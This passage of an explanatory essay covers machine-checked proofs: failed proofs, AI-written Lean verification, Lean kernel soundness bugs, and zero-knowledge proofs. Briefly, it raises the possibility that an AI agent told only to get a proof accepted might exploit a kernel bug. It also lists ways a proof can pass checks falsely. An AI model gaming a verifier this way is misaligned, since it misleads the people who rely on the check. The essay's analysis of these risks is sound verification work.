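where len is a string that records the block's length. The proof used a lemma that holds only if nobody can obtain both kinds of output with the same mask. But an attacker can ask for the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is len. He then receives C = P ⊕ Δ, which gives him a connection between the pad and the mask that the lemma assumed he couldn't have. With a little more arithmetic of this sort, he can produce a one-block message with a valid tag.

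The condition missing from the OCB2 proof was more dangerous than a missing condition in most mathematics papers, because an attacker could violate it deliberately. Cryptographers and a standards body had accepted the proof for 14 years, yet the attack takes only a few lines to describe. Here too, the first link failed, because OCB2 did not have the property that the proof was supposed to establish.

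#### Chord

Chord lets computers in a network find one another's data without a central directory. Each computer keeps a pointer to the next, forming a ring, and a maintenance procedure repairs the ring as computers join or fail. When Ion Stoica and colleagues presented Chord in 2001, they advertised its "provable correctness". Their paper became one of the most cited in computer science and won a test-of-time award in 2011.

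Pamela Zave described the procedure in Alloy, a language with a tool that searches all possible behaviours of a small system. The tool found sequences of events after which the ring never repaired itself, even when nothing else went wrong. In 2012 she reported that no published version of Chord was correct under the conditions its designers had assumed. She later published a corrected version with a proof. It requires the ring to start with a minimum number of computers.

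Chord is evidence that popularity cannot replace careful reading. It had far more than fifty users, many of whom built systems based on it. But users mostly see how a protocol behaves under ordinary conditions, and they may blame a rare failure on their own code. Citations are also weak evidence for a buyer, because a researcher can cite Chord for its design without having read its correctness argument.

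#### Viper

The dispute over the Viper microprocessor was about the wording of the claim. The Ministry of Defence's researchers thought Pygott's simulations justified speaking of a proof down to the logic gates, although Cohn's completed proof stopped well above that level. Reviewers commissioned by NASA disagreed, concluding that the chip had gone through the usual engineering checks but that nobody had formally verified it.

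In 1991 Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to market Viper, sued the Ministry, alleging among other things that it had misrepresented what had been proved. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. Unlike in the other four cases, nobody had shown that the claimed theorem was false. The complaint was that nobody had derived it, which still matters to a customer who has paid for a derivation.

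### Why these cases give no failure rate

These five examples show that experts can accept a false claim about a program, even a short one, for years, but they don't show how often this happens. People remember these cases because the claims failed, and nobody knows how many similar claims turned out to be true. If these were the only failures, the failure rate would be 10% among 50 accepted proofs, but 0.1% among 5,000.

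The true number of failures is also unknown. Cryptographers publish attacks on standards because it brings them recognition, but they have less reason to attack a scheme nobody uses. A company that finds a hole in an unpublished proof about its own product may fix the product without reporting the hole. Some public failures may be harmless, as the gap in the OAEP proof was for people using RSA.

Comparing these cases with the mathematical record, in which nearly all the formalised theorems turned out to be true, would exaggerate the difference. People chose most of those theorems because they were famous, and chose these examples because they had failed. Measuring the difference properly would take random samples from both fields.

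A buyer can learn from the cases which part of a claim to ask about. In four of them, the mistake was in the argument itself, regardless of whether the formal statement was the right one. A machine check of the derivation would have exposed all four mistakes, provided the formal statement made the same claim as the informal one.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

For decades, such checks took too much work for most software. The proof about the operating-system core seL4 took about 20 person-years. In 2019, Lipton agreed with his colleague Harry Lewis that formal verification of large software systems was "still a rarity". Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would change this, since a proof checker would reject any invalid proof an AI system wrote.

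Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company worked with Theorem, a formal methods firm, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use, for example to open images or read compressed files. The 123 came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in libraries. A small test program feeds a library enormous numbers of generated inputs, and OSS-Fuzz checks for crashes.

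The team turned what these tests look for into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they covered 239 of the test programs, and the theorem for each has roughly this form:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

Exiting normally means the program doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail one of the checks its programmers built into it. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so tests could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each test program (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

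The theorems are about compiled processor instructions, so a compiler bug can't undermine them. But the system description covers only self-contained, single-threaded programs running under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. The same library may behave differently in a program that uses several threads, or when another program calls functions that the test never reaches. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

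Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V chips. A compiler translates the same library into different instructions for x86, so the 239 theorems don't carry over automatically, and x86 is also harder to describe formally. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete x86 program running under Linux. That suggests the limit to RISC-V may not last long.

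Claude also found and patched bugs in some of the code the project verified, including bugs that had gone undetected for years. For those libraries, the theorem is about the patched version, so it protects only users who are running that version. Anthropic said it would publish the proofs for programs that had needed no changes and the specifications of those it had failed to prove. This would let outsiders repeat some of the checks and see some of the failures, which is more than most claims of proof offer.

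The project refutes the prediction that no verifier would ever report success on a real program. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read the proofs, which run to 180 million lines, but wrong that this would make them worthless. Their point about changing software still has some force, because the old theorem doesn't cover a new version of a library. Somebody has to redo the proof for the new version, though repeating weeks of work by an AI system is much easier than repeating years of work by experts.

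The project avoided their objection about specifications by choosing a property that is short and nearly the same for every library. Nobody had to specify how an image library should draw an image, so a version that produced a blank picture from every file would still satisfy the theorem. If the team had tried to prove that the libraries give the right answers, it would have needed 123 different specifications, some perhaps as untidy as the French railway's rates of pay.

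*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind project, describes machine-checked proofs about the code that the messaging app Signal uses to agree on encryption keys and keep changing them. The proofs cover a more ambitious property, forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. These depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor's instructions and state what the team wanted to prove, and Lean's kernel can't check whether those lines are right.

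The number of lines people need to read has fallen by a factor of about 250, but 26,000 lines is still a lot, and much of it is as dry as the material De Millo and colleagues complained about. Signal has enough users and enemies that specialists will probably read it all. A company with a less famous product may never get readers from outside the company.

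## What a machine-checked proof adds and what must still be trusted

A machine check can justify confidence in a result even when people can't follow the written proof. In 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have solutions in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Avigad and colleagues found the prose version of the proof mostly incomprehensible, but they saw little doubt that the result is correct because a Lean derivation came with it.

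### How a kernel checks a derivation

A person, a search program or an AI system first proposes a derivation. The kernel then takes each step, finds the rule that the step cites, and compares the formulas with the pattern that the rule allows. Suppose an AI system is trying to prove that the absolute-value program Abs never returns a negative number. It already has these two formulas:

x < 0 → Abs(x) = −x

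x < 0 → 0 ≤ −x

If the next proposed step is 0 ≤ Abs(x), citing the rule of replacement, the kernel rejects it because the rule gives only the conditional x < 0 → 0 ≤ Abs(x). The formula 0 ≤ Abs(x) is true, and a tired referee might have accepted the step, but the kernel checks only whether the step follows the rule.

Once the kernel has accepted every step, a buyer who wants to know whether a derivation exists no longer needs to know who wrote the proof or whether three referees read it independently. Anyone who has the proof file can run the kernel on it again.

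The buyer also has to believe that the logic is sound and that the check worked. That comes down to trusting a short list of things:

- the axioms
- the kernel
- the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into processor instructions, and the runtime, which is the supporting code that the kernel uses while it runs
- the hardware

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Most proofs need at most three, and few mathematicians would worry about any of them. Freer and Subramanian explain all three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second applies when a definition treats different objects as equivalent, as when integers are defined by pairs of natural numbers, and makes those objects equal. The third, the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any non-empty collection without specifying which one.

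Running the check on a second computer catches most hardware faults. To guard against mistakes in the kernel, people also run a separately written kernel, such as Nanoda. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, lists four kernels that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche checks Lean's main library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

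A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a bad proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to affect both languages, so a proof that passes both versions is fairly safe from such bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls how people rushed to use con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely linked to the prime numbers.

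### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

The words "checked in Lean" can still mislead. In a November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about such a claim, particularly if an AI system wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four, which are roughly these:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
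3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the problem of matching statements with a Lean formula that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formula is false. Lean will still accept it as a statement, because a statement can be well formed without being true. A sound kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, so trying to prove it would expose the mistake. If a mistake instead left the statement true but too weak, the kernel could accept a proof and the mistake could go unnoticed.

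Other statements take far longer to check. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't in Lean's main library. For the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He thinks by far the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a mistake in one of those definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

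Authors can more easily check formalisations of their own results. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI-written code had formalised his results correctly. But Taylor already knew what his theorems were supposed to mean, and a buyer reading a company's specification usually doesn't have that advantage.

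Code compiles if Lean can process all of it without errors, which normally includes running the kernel. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, he used a sandbox in case the code deleted his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. So only people with a similar machine can rerun the check on the largest proofs. Another Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to such sizes.

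Code can also compile without proving the theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines list several ways this can happen. The build may skip the file that contains the main proof. An author may type "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof, or add a false axiom and derive the theorem from it. An author can also redefine the natural numbers, so that a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else.

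Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses shows whether it relies on a placeholder or an added axiom, but not whether a definition was changed. A program called Comparator helps detect changed definitions. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the person checking the claim writes the statement in one file and leaves the proof blank. The person claiming a proof supplies a second file, and Comparator checks that it proves the same statement using only permitted axioms.

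### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's October 2026 release is a good case for these questions. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers about 372 problems. Buzzard says around 45% of the papers have some Lean code, which comes to about 325 papers, and he counts 290 theorems with Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. These figures variously count papers, problems, theorems and complete proofs, so a reader needs to check what each one covers before dividing one by another.

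For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might think a machine had checked the proof of the conjecture, which OpenAI never claimed. Buzzard has the impression that the company released the papers while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

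For the remaining theorems, somebody still has to compare each Lean statement with the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they match. A week later, Avigad and colleagues, who include Buzzard, reported that many pairs differ in subtle or significant ways. In November, Buzzard wrote that people hadn't yet run all the tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. The code may prove a narrower result than the paper, so a difference between them needn't mean that the paper is wrong.

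None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had Lean code. This is what one would expect if machine checking works, but it's weak evidence. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so even if the code made no difference, three independent withdrawals would all come from that group about one time in six:

0.55³ ≈ 0.17

If the three papers shared a single mistake, the evidence is even weaker. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

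### Two bugs in Lean

Kernel bugs of the kind Buzzard asked about do occur. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add 1 when it's odd. Extensive testing has never found an exception. Lean's kernel wrongly accepted the disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short derivation of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

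De Moura (2026) explains what caused the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define a new kind of object by listing the ways to build it, and the definition may refer to itself inside another kind of object. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles the inner part, here the list of smaller trees, by generating a helper definition. If the inner part had an ingredient that none of the ways of building it used, the helper omitted that ingredient and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put nonsense there and derive a contradiction from it.

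Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads the code would reject the invalid definition first. But Lean also lets people write programs that send definitions straight to the kernel. According to the release note from Lean (2026), even Comparator could accept a proof that exploited the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug, and later added tests and stricter checks to the kernel.

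An honest author is very unlikely to write such a proof by accident. This is less certain for an AI agent whose only instruction is to make the kernel accept something, and Lean's guide to validating proofs classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. Breitner hasn't yet seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to, but he notes that people had found very few serious kernel bugs until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026. Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, the developers repaired another such bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026).

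More worryingly, Kumar's disproof also passed Nanoda, the main independent kernel. Nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, but Kumar had used an older version. The part of the disproof that Lean's kernel never inspected contained the kind of expression that the old Nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda.

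If two kernels have unrelated faults, they will rarely both accept the same honest mistake. They offer less protection against someone searching for an invalid proof that both kernels accept, because then only the existence of such a proof and the difficulty of finding it matter.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He would rather put less into the kernel. Isabelle's developers laboriously derived the machinery for definitions like the tree from a few basic principles. A mistake in that machinery can't cause a contradiction, because the kernel checks everything the machinery produces.

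Two days later de Moura reported some evidence in favour of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught all the ones he found. This shows that a second kernel would have stopped some attacks, though it doesn't quite meet Paulson's challenge, since Selsam was hunting for bugs and Nanoda hadn't flagged anybody's actual proof. The two remedies can be used together, and Lean's developers are also working on simpler kernels.

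Another bug was outside the kernel. Lean allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than deriving the result step by step. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug that the security firm Trail of Bits found in a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. A proof could use both answers to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

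Lean's editor marked this nonsense as a checked proof. However, a proof that relies on compiled code has an extra axiom in its list of axioms, so anyone who asked for that list would have seen something unusual. The developers fixed the underlying memory problem within about three hours and the disagreement between the two answers within five days.

### Why a logic can't establish its own soundness

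A proof about the kernel, like the one for con-leche, answers some of these worries, but two theorems limit what it can do. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies not only to set theory but to every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, so none of them can prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved something more general. Write Prov(P) for the formal statement that the system has a derivation of P. Löb's theorem says that if the system can derive

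Prov(P) → P

then it can already derive P. So a consistent system can't derive, for every P, that P is true if it has a derivation. It can do so only for statements it can derive anyway. If P is a contradiction, the formula amounts to saying that the system is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's. Such a proof wouldn't be much comfort in any case, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

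These theorems mean that nobody can prove in Lean, without a further assumption, that Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction. People can still use Lean to prove that a kernel follows those rules. According to de Moura, the proof for con-leche assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in that theory. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which a sceptic may call circular. An undiscovered bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through, but the bug would have to affect this particular proof, and other kernels can check the proof too.

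### How verified software has held up

Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that early use and testing had found 16 defects in the code of seL4, an operating-system core, and that verification then found another 144. The proof relies on listed assumptions about hardware and low-level code, and it doesn't rule out timing channels, through which a program can learn secrets by measuring how long operations take.

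In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that lets an ordinary program read the operating system's memory through a timing channel. The developers of seL4 had to add a workaround for those chips. No step of the proof was wrong, but a customer who had heard only that seL4 was "proved secure" could have been surprised, whereas reading the list of assumptions would at least have helped them see where to expect trouble.

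Xuejun Yang and colleagues described their random tests of C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of various compilers. The tests found no errors in the verified section of the compiler CompCert, but they did find errors in its front end, which had no proof at the time.

They also found a mistake in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. When a program needed a lot of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the lowest value it can hold is −32,768. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof couldn't cover it. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so the mistake didn't silently produce a wrong program.

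In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems in which several computers work together over a network. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system, the network or other software. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. One system's proof relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but the system sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that sometimes delivers duplicates.

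Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that coordinate the computers, although such bugs are common even in mature unverified systems. The proofs had evidently prevented bugs in the code they covered. The team also built ordinary tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

*who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment in which Claude ran about 106 million automated tests over roughly 19 hours on a verified Lean library for compressed files. The tests produced four inputs that crashed the program and uncovered a serious memory error in Lean's runtime.

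Most of the bugs in these examples were in parts the proofs didn't cover. A company that has only an unwritten proof faces the same risks there, usually without a list of assumptions its testers could use to decide where to look. The table compares the two kinds of proof on each thing a buyer has to believe.

| What the buyer has to believe | Unwritten proof | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
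| A derivation exists | The buyer relies on an informal argument and on whoever has read it. | A kernel has accepted the derivation, and anyone with the files and a big enough computer can repeat the check. |
| The logic and axioms are sound | Often nobody has named the axioms. Experts generally take the logic for granted. | The software lists the axioms. The buyer also trusts the kernel, compiler and hardware, and other kernels can reduce that risk. |
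| The formal statement says what was meant | There may be no formal statement, only a phrase with several possible meanings. | People can read the exact statement, though it may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The kernel can't compare it with anyone's intentions. |
| The system description matches the real system | The description may be vague or missing, which makes its assumptions hard to test. | The description is explicit, so engineers can test its assumptions, but the proof can't establish that they hold. |

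## Being shown that a proof exists without seeing it

A buyer can have good evidence that a formal proof exists without getting a copy of it. The machine that built the proof may have discarded the steps, the file may be too large to read, or the owner may want to keep it secret. Such evidence can be much stronger than an expert's word. But a person or machine must have produced the proof first, so a company that claims only that somebody could write one can't offer this evidence.

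### Theorems without stored steps

In the early 1970s Robin Milner built a proof assistant called LCF at Stanford. It stored every step of a proof, so long proofs soon filled the computer's memory. In Edinburgh, Milner and his colleagues redesigned it to keep only the theorems. They wrote a new programming language for it, ML, which sorts values into types and rejects code that mixes them up. One type was "theorem", and only a short list of axioms and procedures, one procedure for each rule of the logic, could create a value of that type.

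For example, the procedure for the rule that derives B from A → B and A takes two theorems. If the first has the form A → B and the second is exactly A, it returns the theorem B. Otherwise it reports an error. Users can write any program on top of these procedures, including a careless search program, but it can produce a theorem only by applying the rules. So when the system displays B as a theorem, the computer has carried out a whole derivation of it, even if it stored none of the steps. HOL, which Cohn used to verify parts of Viper, inherited this design.

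Anyone who runs the commands gets about as much assurance as an ordinary kernel check gives, but still has to read the definitions behind the theorem and any axioms the user added.

Letting a Lean proof rely on compiled code is riskier, because then nothing carries out the derivation. Freer and Subramanian say compiled code can run the same calculation 10,000 times faster than the kernel.

### When a solver finds no counterexample

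To find out whether a program can fail, engineers often use a solver, which looks for a way to make a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. They write the formula so that only a faulty run would make it true. Any suitable values the solver finds describe a counterexample that anyone can test, but if it reports that there are none, there is no example to test. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading solvers have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which leaves plenty of room for subtle bugs.

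A solver can support its answer with a certificate. The simplest kind uses a single rule, resolution: from "A or p" and "B or not p", infer "A or B". Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, give the example of a program that adds up three numbers but skips an addition if the total would go over a maximum. To keep the example small, each number is 0 or 1 and the maximum is 1. Four variables describe the first addition:

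- s: the running total is 1
- a: the next number is 1
- c: the program carries out the addition
- v: the addition overflows

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not c or not s or not a | the program skips the addition if there is no room |
| 2 | c or not v | an overflow requires an addition |
| 3 | s or not v | an overflow requires a running total of 1 |
| 4 | a or not v | an overflow requires a next number of 1 |
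| 5 | not c or not a or not v | resolution, lines 1 and 3 |
| 6 | not c or not v | resolution, lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | not v | resolution, lines 2 and 6 |

Similar steps rule out an overflow in the second addition. The solver's formula also includes the assumption that at least one addition overflowed, so two more resolutions produce a contradiction, which means no faulty run exists.

A second program can check this list without knowing how the solver found it. Karthikeyan and colleagues report that one widely used certificate format now has a formally verified checker, and that checking such a certificate can now take less time than solving the problem. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that turns certificates from the solver cvc5 into Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel then checks.

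Without certificates, people sometimes run two solvers on the same question. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) looks back at a study of cryptographic hardware in which the solvers Z3 and CVC5 agreed on all 363 questions. Nobody has formally verified either solver, but they are unlikely to have made the same mistake 363 times. However, the result also depended on the Python code that translated the hardware into formulas, and the solvers could agree on a formula that described the hardware incorrectly.

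A program can be faulty even if its certificate is flawless, because the certificate covers only the formula made from the program. Luo and colleagues used a tool called CBMC to turn C programs into formulas. CBMC copies out each loop a fixed number of times, so the formula covers only runs that stay within that limit. If CBMC made 20 copies of a loop, the certificate wouldn't rule out a fault that appears on the thirtieth pass.

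### Reading a few random places

A certificate can be exponentially longer than the formula it is about, so even a machine may not have time to read it. Spot checks on an ordinary derivation don't help much, because if one of a million lines is wrong, a reader who checks 20 random lines has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. A probabilistically checkable proof is a derivation rewritten so that a mistake in one place shows up almost everywhere.

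Polynomials make this possible. Give each line of a thousand-line derivation an error value, which is 0 if the line follows the rules and some other number if it doesn't. Then find the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through all thousand values. If every line is right, this polynomial is 0 everywhere. If even one line is wrong, it can be 0 at no more than 999 points. Suppose the arithmetic wraps round at the prime number 1,000,003, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock, so that there are 1,000,003 points to choose from. The chance that a random point fails to reveal the bad line is then at most

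999 / 1,000,003 ≈ 0.001

Reading one random value of the polynomial misses the mistake at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% for reading one random line of the original derivation.

The reader also has to make sure that the author really calculated these values from a derivation and didn't just write down a million zeros. The full constructions use further random tests for this, which makes them complicated. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that such a rewriting is always possible. The new text is longer, but the reader needs only a fixed number of its bits, however long the derivation was. A correct proof always passes. If no derivation of the claimed length exists, one check misses this at most half the time, whatever the author wrote. Twenty independent checks all miss it with a probability of at most

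(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. In the earlier illustration, an expert's approval multiplied the buyer's odds by about 3.2. Twenty passed checks would multiply them by about a million, assuming that a company with a true claim has the derivation and can pass.

The author must commit to the text before the reader picks which places to check, or a dishonest author could alter only those places. Passing the checks supports only the claim that some derivation exists, since a text with a few damaged bits may also pass. The reader must still read the whole formal statement, because the random checks apply only to the proof.

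Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, built a related system for solver certificates. Its verifier, the program that does the checking, never reads the certificate. It puts random questions to two provers, programs that have the certificate, and compares their answers. The provers mustn't communicate, because they could then coordinate false answers. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary checker, but the provers took about 150 times as long as a solver.

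But a buyer can't tell whether two programs on a seller's computers are secretly communicating, so Czerner and colleagues consider such protocols suitable for catching accidental errors but not for security. A buyer who suspects the seller of cheating needs a method that works against a single dishonest prover.

### Convincing someone without showing the proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that it has a valid derivation while revealing nothing else. Cryptographers came up with the idea in the mid-1980s. In a classic example, the prover knows how to colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ, and wants to keep the colouring secret.

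1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, for example turning everything red into blue, and locks each country's colour in its own box.
2. The verifier picks a border.
3. The prover opens the boxes for the two countries on that border, and the verifier checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this with a new random swap.

The verifier only ever sees two different colours in random order, which reveal nothing about the rest of the map. If the map has no valid colouring, at least one border must fail in every round. With 100 borders, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking a bad one each time, so the prover's chance of surviving 1,400 rounds is at most

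0.99¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000008

On a computer, cryptographic commitments replace the boxes. The prover can't change a committed value, and the verifier can't read it until the prover opens it.

This works for theorems because a computer can translate the claim "this statement has a derivation of at most a million lines" into a map that has a valid colouring exactly when the derivation exists. Someone who has the derivation can turn it into a valid colouring. But the maps would be enormous, so practical systems encode derivations more directly.

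### Secret proofs about programs

Luo and colleagues built one such system, ZKUNSAT, for resolution certificates. The formula is public, and the prover commits to each line of the secret certificate. ZKUNSAT represents the lines as polynomials and checks each resolution step by testing equations between polynomials at random points. The verifier learns only the number of steps in the certificate and the size of its largest line.

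ZKUNSAT confirmed safety properties of several Linux and Windows device drivers in under five minutes each. For programs that calculate with decimals, the slowest successful check took about three hours, and a certificate with 600,000 steps used up the available memory. The two sides also had to exchange up to 210 megabytes of data in tests with 3,000 steps.

Karthikeyan and colleagues found that ZKUNSAT runs short of memory because it needs a separate line and a separate commitment for each resolution, whereas solvers often combine many resolutions in one line. By handling resolutions in groups of 16, they processed 357 of 510 test certificates in 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 220 before. However, the test formulas came from a 2002 competition, and modern ones tend to have much larger certificates. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extended the approach to a richer kind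 of formula common in software verification.

### Secret proofs of Lean theorems

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh's *zkPi* was the first system of this kind for Lean theorems. The prover writes out every inference that Lean's kernel would make, and zkPi produces a cryptographic proof that each one follows a rule. Anyone can check the resulting file without asking the prover questions. For the examples in the paper, the file was 240 bytes long.

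Producing that file took 23 seconds for the theorem that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", and about 49 minutes for the correctness of a sorting program. Checking it took between 0.15 and 26 seconds. Laufer and colleagues also tried zkPi on 2,000 theorems from two Lean libraries. It succeeded with 57.9% of those from the standard library but only 14.1% of those from mathlib, the main mathematical library. It ran out of memory on more than half of the mathlib theorems, partly because it proved every theorem from first principles, whereas Lean's kernel can rely on theorems it has already checked. Many of the other mathlib theorems used Lean features that zkPi doesn't support.

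In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by running Nanoda, an independent Lean checker, inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program correctly. The method covers all of Lean, but it is slow. Theorems as simple as n + m = m + n took 15 to 19 minutes, although Lean itself checks them in under three milliseconds. The resulting cryptographic proofs were about 4 kilobytes each and took about 0.3 seconds to check. Most of the 15 to 19 minutes went to a final step that takes the same time for any theorem, so a theorem twice as hard wouldn't take twice as long.

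According to Freer and Subramanian, the Ix project aims to fit a proof of everything in mathlib into about one kilobyte, but it was at a very early stage in March 2026. None of these systems has hidden a proof anywhere near the size of Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What a hidden proof leaves open

In zkPi's experiments, the chance that its random checks would let an invalid proof through was below 1 in 2²¹⁴, so a buyer has more reason to worry about the cryptography and the code. In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a more efficient quantum method for breaking a common type of encryption, without revealing the method. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that a false claim also passed Google's original verifier, because the program that did the checking had bugs. Google has since fixed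 them, and its own claim still stands.

Secrecy also makes such mistakes harder to notice. Lean's kernel and an old version of Nanoda both accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and people could trace the faults because they had the file. If Kumar had published only a zero-knowledge proof made with that version of Nanoda, they would have seen a few kilobytes of data and a message that the check had succeeded.

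The exact statement being proved has to be public, and it may be narrower than the announcement suggests. Google's paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the exact wording of its statement. Google proved that it has a circuit, within stated size limits, that correctly performs one operation on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. This test result is strong evidence that the circuit works in general, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is correct for every input.

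Readers also can't rely on an informal summary of the theorem. Laufer and colleagues used zkPi to prove the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. Their first description mistakenly has n pigeons and n + 1 holes, which would make the principle false. The cryptographic proof is about the Lean statement, which is correct.

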